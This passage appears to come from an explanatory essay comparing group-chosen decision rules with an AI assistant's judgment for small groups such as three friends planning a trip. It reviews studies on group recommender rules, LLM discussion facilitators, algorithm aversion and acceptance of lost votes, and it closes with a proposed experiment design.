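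Reporting only group-level results protects individual ratings less than it seems to, especially in small groups. Felfernig and colleagues give examples of explanations that mention no individual ratings, such as saying that a majority considers an item a good choice. Such an explanation can hide one person's rating in a group of forty. But if three friends see that trip A scored 17 in total, Ana and Ben, who know each other's ratings of 9 and 8, can work out that Cai gave it a 0.

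The need stays better hidden if the assistant accounts for it before anybody sees a list. The assistant could privately ask all three friends for the most they can spend, then search only below the lowest figure. Nobody would see Ben block an expensive trip, because none would appear. The friends would have to trust that the assistant had left out trips only for that reason. They would also lose a possible solution, since Ana might gladly have paid part of Ben's fare if she had known about his limit.

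### Which inequalities suit a rule and which suit judgment

A rule works better than the assistant's judgment when the inequality lasts and everyone can see it. The group can settle such cases once. If Ana always pays most of the rent, it might give her vote more weight, and if one friend can't eat nuts, it might set a standing ban on unsafe restaurants. A rule also works better for members who have to hide their reasons, if it lets them object without explaining why.

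When stakes vary from one decision to the next, the choice of method depends on how many decisions the group makes. A group that meets every week can use saved votes or labels, so it has less need to guess who cares most. These methods will probably help more if the group has an even number of members or if one member keeps losing. Three friends who take one holiday a year would wait far too long for saved votes or labels to even things out.

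An assistant's judgment is better than a group-chosen rule when a member has a large stake that nobody foresaw and is willing to explain it, as with Cai's operation a month before the trip. Weights set earlier could not have allowed for the operation, and an assistant is less likely to make a mistake when stakes are so unequal. Judgment also works better for needs that members describe in words, though the group should choose any trustee itself.

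When stakes are only slightly unequal, neither weights nor an assistant's estimates help much. If Ana has twice as much at stake as either Ben or Cai, even an assistant that always correctly identifies her as the person with the most at stake can only match a simple majority vote, and the friends do worse whenever it picks the wrong person.

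## Which approach people prefer

No published experiment seems to directly compare groups that choose their own rule with groups that leave the decision to a language model's judgment. The nearest studies each test part of the question. In some, outsiders judge different rules. Others compare a formula with a discussion or add a language model to a discussion, and others test whether people would rather have an algorithm or a person decide for them.

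These studies also measure different things: whether people like a process, whether they accept decisions that go against them, and whether the process serves them well. A process can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another, as happened in several of the studies. Suppose the friends let an assistant use its judgment for a year. Ana may like this because nobody has to argue. Cai may like it too, until the assistant picks the boat and Cai refuses to go. All three could be happy with the arrangement and still get worse trips than a simple rule would have given them.

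How fair the members think a decision is (perceived fairness) can also differ from whether it met a standard such as counting everyone's wishes equally or letting everyone speak (actual fairness). A survey can measure perceived fairness, but someone has to specify the standard before actual fairness can be measured.

### How outsiders rate the rules

The restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues also collected ratings for each of the six fixed rules, on a scale from −3 to 3.

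| Rule | Fair to all members | Members will be satisfied | Members will agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive rule | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

About 40 people judged each rule, so the small gaps between the top three mean little. Majority rule did surprisingly badly, given that many groups would probably name it first. The researchers' version was calculated from the ratings each restaurant received, so a plain vote might have done better.

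The type of group mattered much more than the rule. Some of the invented groups had similar tastes, while others had one dissenter, two camps or no pattern. In the analysis of fairness, the differences between types of group were about 50 times as large as chance would produce, while the differences between rules were only about twice as large. A group whose members like the same things will probably be happy with any sensible method.

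Outsiders can be a poor guide to what the people affected want. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), 987 Americans said whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide welfare claims, which concern one person at a time. The program would decide one to six weeks sooner than the usual eight weeks, but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. Of the 506 people who answered from their own point of view, about a fifth claimed welfare, and these claimants were more averse to the program than the others across the 36 combinations of speed and error. An average over everybody would mostly reflect people with nothing at stake. In the same way, Ana and Ben could sincerely recommend a method for choosing boat trips that Cai would never accept.

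*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a system for voting on projects that comes closer to a rule its users helped to make, because its designers developed the budget-sharing algorithm with other people. Of 32 respondents, 10 said the algorithm had influenced their choices, 15 said it hadn't, and 7 were unsure or gave mixed answers. One of the 10 stopped spending individual votes on personal favorites, and another dropped projects that already had strong support from the groups. Some of the 15 still accepted the result as fair. The paper concludes that trusting the principle of balance can matter as much as understanding the details. This would help a group that wants a slightly complicated rule, but the study had no comparison group with a rule made entirely by someone else, so it can't show whether helping to design the algorithm made people trust it.

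### A formula against a discussion

Two older studies compared a fixed formula with ordinary discussion. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017), Lee and Baykal tested Spliddit, the fair-division website that Lee used again in the 2019 experiment on adjusting results.

In the first study, 55 people used the website to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for winning a game. They rated the results about 5 out of 7 for fairness on average, but 30% rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's division that low. About two-thirds thought an even split was essential to fairness, even when people had received what they asked for. One participant who came out ahead said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair." Others wanted to give something up for a person with a better reason, but the website didn't let them.

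Most participants compared the website with talking before being asked to. Seven thought discussion would have allowed more compromise. But nine considered the website fairer because it was objective, and fourteen, a quarter of the total, valued it as a go-between in awkward situations; one of them said that nobody wants to tell another person that they did less work.

In the second study, an experiment, Lee and Baykal asked 103 people to imagine they shared a house and had to clean the kitchen before a party. The participants then actually did the chores, which included mopping the floor, washing dishes and sorting papers. In 16 groups, the members entered their preferences privately and Spliddit assigned the work. The other 17 groups had ten minutes to discuss how to divide it.

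People rated the fairness of their own chores 6 out of 7 after a discussion and 4.76 after using Spliddit. They also thought the division for the whole group was fairer after a discussion, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 29.6, p < 0.0001). They held the same views after doing the chores.

The preference for discussion depended partly on how much influence people had in the group. The researchers asked people whether they tended to lead group discussions and whether they had less influence than others. Those with a lot of influence thought the group's division was much fairer after a discussion, while those with little influence rated the two methods about the same. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). One participant who had taken the lead said, "I was able to get my pick of tasks." Another had kept quiet, let the others choose first, and washed the dishes.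 If Cai is the quiet one, the high average for discussion may reflect Ana's view more than Cai's.

This experiment doesn't necessarily count against rules, because the discussion groups often made their own, or something close to them. One group sorted the chores into long and short ones, and everybody took one of each. In others, people volunteered for what they liked and split the rest, or gave chores to whoever had experience, such as a participant who had squeezed a lot of lemons in restaurant kitchens. The Spliddit groups, by contrast, had to use a formula someone else had picked. So the result fits the view that people like a standard they set themselves, but hearing one another's reasons or being able to volunteer could explain it equally well.

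The participants were also mostly strangers who could divide the work in many ways. Someone who takes an unpopular chore to be kind can get something in return, but three friends taking one trip together have less to trade.

### A language model in the discussion

The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues shows how people feel about a language model that joins the conversation without making the decision. In the larger of its two studies, 675 people in groups of three each completed three rounds in random order. In one, they talked without a facilitator. In another, a language model summarized the discussion. In the third, the model followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for instance, people agreed too quickly or gave no reasons.

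At the end, participants preferred having a facilitator to having none by a statistically significant margin. People who liked the summaries mostly said the recaps gave the discussion structure, while those who liked the principles-based version said it asked good questions. Many in both groups also said the facilitator made sure everyone was included.

The preference for a facilitator may have been weaker than it sounds. Two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so someone choosing at random would pick a facilitated round two-thirds of the time. Among the explanations from people who preferred no facilitator, the researchers counted 239 that mentioned how well the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred no facilitator, close to the one third expected from random choice.

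Ratings that people gave straight after each round also show no advantage for the facilitator.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summaries | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages written by the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

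The last row shows the variance in the number of messages each member sent, so a lower figure means a more even discussion. The differences are within the margin of error. Perceived inclusion did not match actual inclusion, and Parisi and colleagues could show this only because they had chosen a standard for inclusion and counted messages.

In the smaller study, 204 people compared three models and preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku. The two preferred models wrote more than twice as much as Haiku. In a five-minute discussion, GPT-5 mini wrote about 580 words and the three group members together wrote about 100. People wrote slightly more in groups with Haiku. If Ana judges assistants by how helpful they feel, she might choose the one that leaves Ben and Cai the least room to talk.

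The facilitators' largest effect on the donations was a drop for the Global Fund for Women, of 5.5 percentage points with the principles-based version and 3.8 with the summarizing version. The researchers suggest this could happen without any bias against the charity. When one member proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often repeated it in a tidy summary, and the whole group then used those numbers as a starting point. An assistant that sums up the friends' chat could likewise turn Ana's first remark about sailing into the starting point for their decision.

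The task was easy, which left a facilitator little room to help. All the members had the same information about the charities, and a typical group reached the highest possible agreement score. People who said the allocation mattered to them were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (the correlation was −0.32) and somewhat more likely to prefer the principles-based one. That suggests people may want more help choosing a holiday than a film, although a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in preferences unexplained.

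Tessler and colleagues found that group members tended to prefer statements written by the Habermas Machine, a language model system, to those written by a human mediator. The system also left groups less divided than they began. But these members already disagreed, so there was division to reduce.

### An algorithm or a person

In an online experiment about redistributing money, Chugunova and Luhan (2024, *Ruled by robots*) let participants choose whether a person or an algorithm would decide, and more than 60% chose the algorithm. They found that fear of a person being biased did not explain this preference.

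In an experiment reported in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide how much they earned for completing tasks, but they were happier with the decisions when a person made them. So asking people in advance which decider they want can give a different answer from asking how they feel about the result. Participants tolerated an algorithm's decision that went against their own interests as long as it followed at least one principle of fairness.

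The friends may well prefer an assistant to a human decider, such as Ana choosing for everyone. But the experiment doesn't show whether they should give the assistant a rule, because it compares an algorithm with a person, not two ways of using an algorithm. An assistant that uses its judgment gains nothing from the decision, like the algorithm, but it can weigh the same facts differently next time, like a person. The finding about principles is weak evidence for rules, since members can more easily recognize a principle that somebody has stated.

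Conversely, people sometimes do better with a machine and still don't want it. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments with a "collective risk dilemma", a game in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Some participants let an artificial agent play for them, either picking a ready-made one or programming its behavior. Both methods made groups significantly more likely to succeed. Participants who programmed an agent also seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than people playing for themselves.

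Afterwards, most said they would rather play the game themselves. The review suggests this may be because some members ended up with much more than others. That would be a reasonable objection, since a group can reach its target while one member pays for most of it. Programming an agent is a bit like stating a rule, and picking a ready-made one is a bit like trusting an assistant's judgment, but the review doesn't report which option people preferred.

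### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Members who get what they want have little reason to question the method, so the losers' reaction is a harder test of it. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's acceptance of a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI and Collective Decisions* by putting every participant on the losing side.

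The 181 participants voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the American minimum wage to $30 an hour. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half explored a display that placed other people on a scale from opposition to support and played recordings of those people describing their experiences. Each participant then saw a simulated majority decision that went against their vote, three times in a row.

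Among people who hadn't done the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also raised their willingness to abide by the result by 0.34, though this effect was less certain (p = 0.06). It had no meaningful effect on what they thought of the proposals.

The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but it also weakened the benefit of the display. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. One interviewed participant took a favorable decision as a sign that "they must have listened", but didn't feel heard when a decision went the other way. This complicates the idea that listening to members makes them accept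 losing more readily. If Cai writes the assistant a long message about seasickness and then has to go on the boat, Cai may be angrier than if the friends had simply voted.

The researchers had prepared the results in advance, and they selected the people in the display so that the average opinion would match. Several participants who never saw the display were suspicious, and one said "it's rigged". The display's sincere personal stories made people trust the fixed results. One participant who saw it wondered whether the percentages were real but became convinced on hearing their own recording. The recordings were genuine, but the sample didn't fairly represent the participants' opinions.

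This supports showing a group of friends everyone's reasons next to the decision, whichever approach they use. Doing so takes little effort and probably makes losing easier to accept. But it would also make an unfair decision easier to accept, so the friends would still need to check how the assistant reached it. The experiment doesn't show which approach makes losing easier to accept, because every participant lost to what looked like a majority.

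### Being well served

It is easiest to measure whether a method serves a group well when the task has a right answer, as in the hiring exercise in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. A facilitator that didn't know the answer summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, while 26 of 46 groups did with each type of facilitator. Participants rated the shared facilitator as more usable, although groups did equally well with both.

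Some of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. Facilitated groups were far more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate, right or wrong. That would raise the number of correct groups even if individual members' judgment hadn't improved much.

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared 281 groups, each with no facilitator, a single message of advice, a human facilitator or a language model. It counted an option as the group's choice if most members picked it. It also worked out what each group would have chosen under a rule that weights every piece of information equally.

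| Help the group received | Chose the best option | Would have chosen it with the equal-weight rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| Language model | 23% | 63% |

The kind of help made no statistically significant difference in either column. But in every condition the rule would have found the best option more often than the groups did, and with the language model nearly three times as often. The groups seem to have had useful information but weighed it badly, for example by giving more importance to what they knew about one of the options.

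This is the closest these studies come to showing that a rule can serve a group better than judgment, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The group made the judgment itself, and the language model only helped with the discussion. Also, a rule that counts pieces of information has an advantage if the designers defined the best option by a similar count, as they did in the hiring exercise.

A choice of trip has no best option in that sense. Each friend could rate the trip again after getting home, but combining those ratings also requires a rule, and each rule tends to score best by its own measure. A fair comparison would report both the total and the lowest rating and let the members decide which they care about.

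### What a direct comparison would need

A direct experiment seems feasible. Researchers could recruit groups of real friends who have something to decide, such as where to spend a paid evening out. Some groups would choose their own rule before seeing the options, and others would leave the choice to an assistant's judgment. The researchers would give a third set of groups a rule, to separate the effect of having a rule from the effect of having chosen it. Before hearing the result, members would say how much they liked the process. Right after hearing it, they would say whether they accepted it, and after the evening out, they would say how it went.

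The number of groups depends on the size of the difference. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), comparing two sets of people takes about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each set, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. If a study is mainly about losers and each group of three has one, $n$ is also the number of groups.

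| Difference to detect | Groups of three per approach | People in all three sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 567 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 1,575 |
| 0.125 | about 1,000 | about 9,000 |

The sample in the first row is smaller than the charity experiment's. The effect in the last row is about as large as the gap in fairness between the picks of Waterschoot and colleagues' system and those of the best fixed rule, so a study of ordinary size could easily miss it. Groups in which everybody gets their favorite would have no losers, so the researchers would need extra groups to replace them.

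Comparing losers is also hard because different methods produce different losers. With the friends' original ratings, majority rule leaves Cai with a 0, while the additive rule leaves Ana with a 5 and Ben with a 4. If losers complained less under the additive rule, it might only be because they had lost less. Fulay and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the results, but it would be wrong to do that with a real holiday.

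The researchers could compare the two methods without deceiving participants. Each group would choose a rule and the assistant would make its own pick, with both results hidden from everyone. A coin toss would then decide which result the group sees and has to follow. In groups where both methods lead to the same restaurant, the same people lose by the same amount whichever way the coin lands, so any difference in how members react would come from the method.
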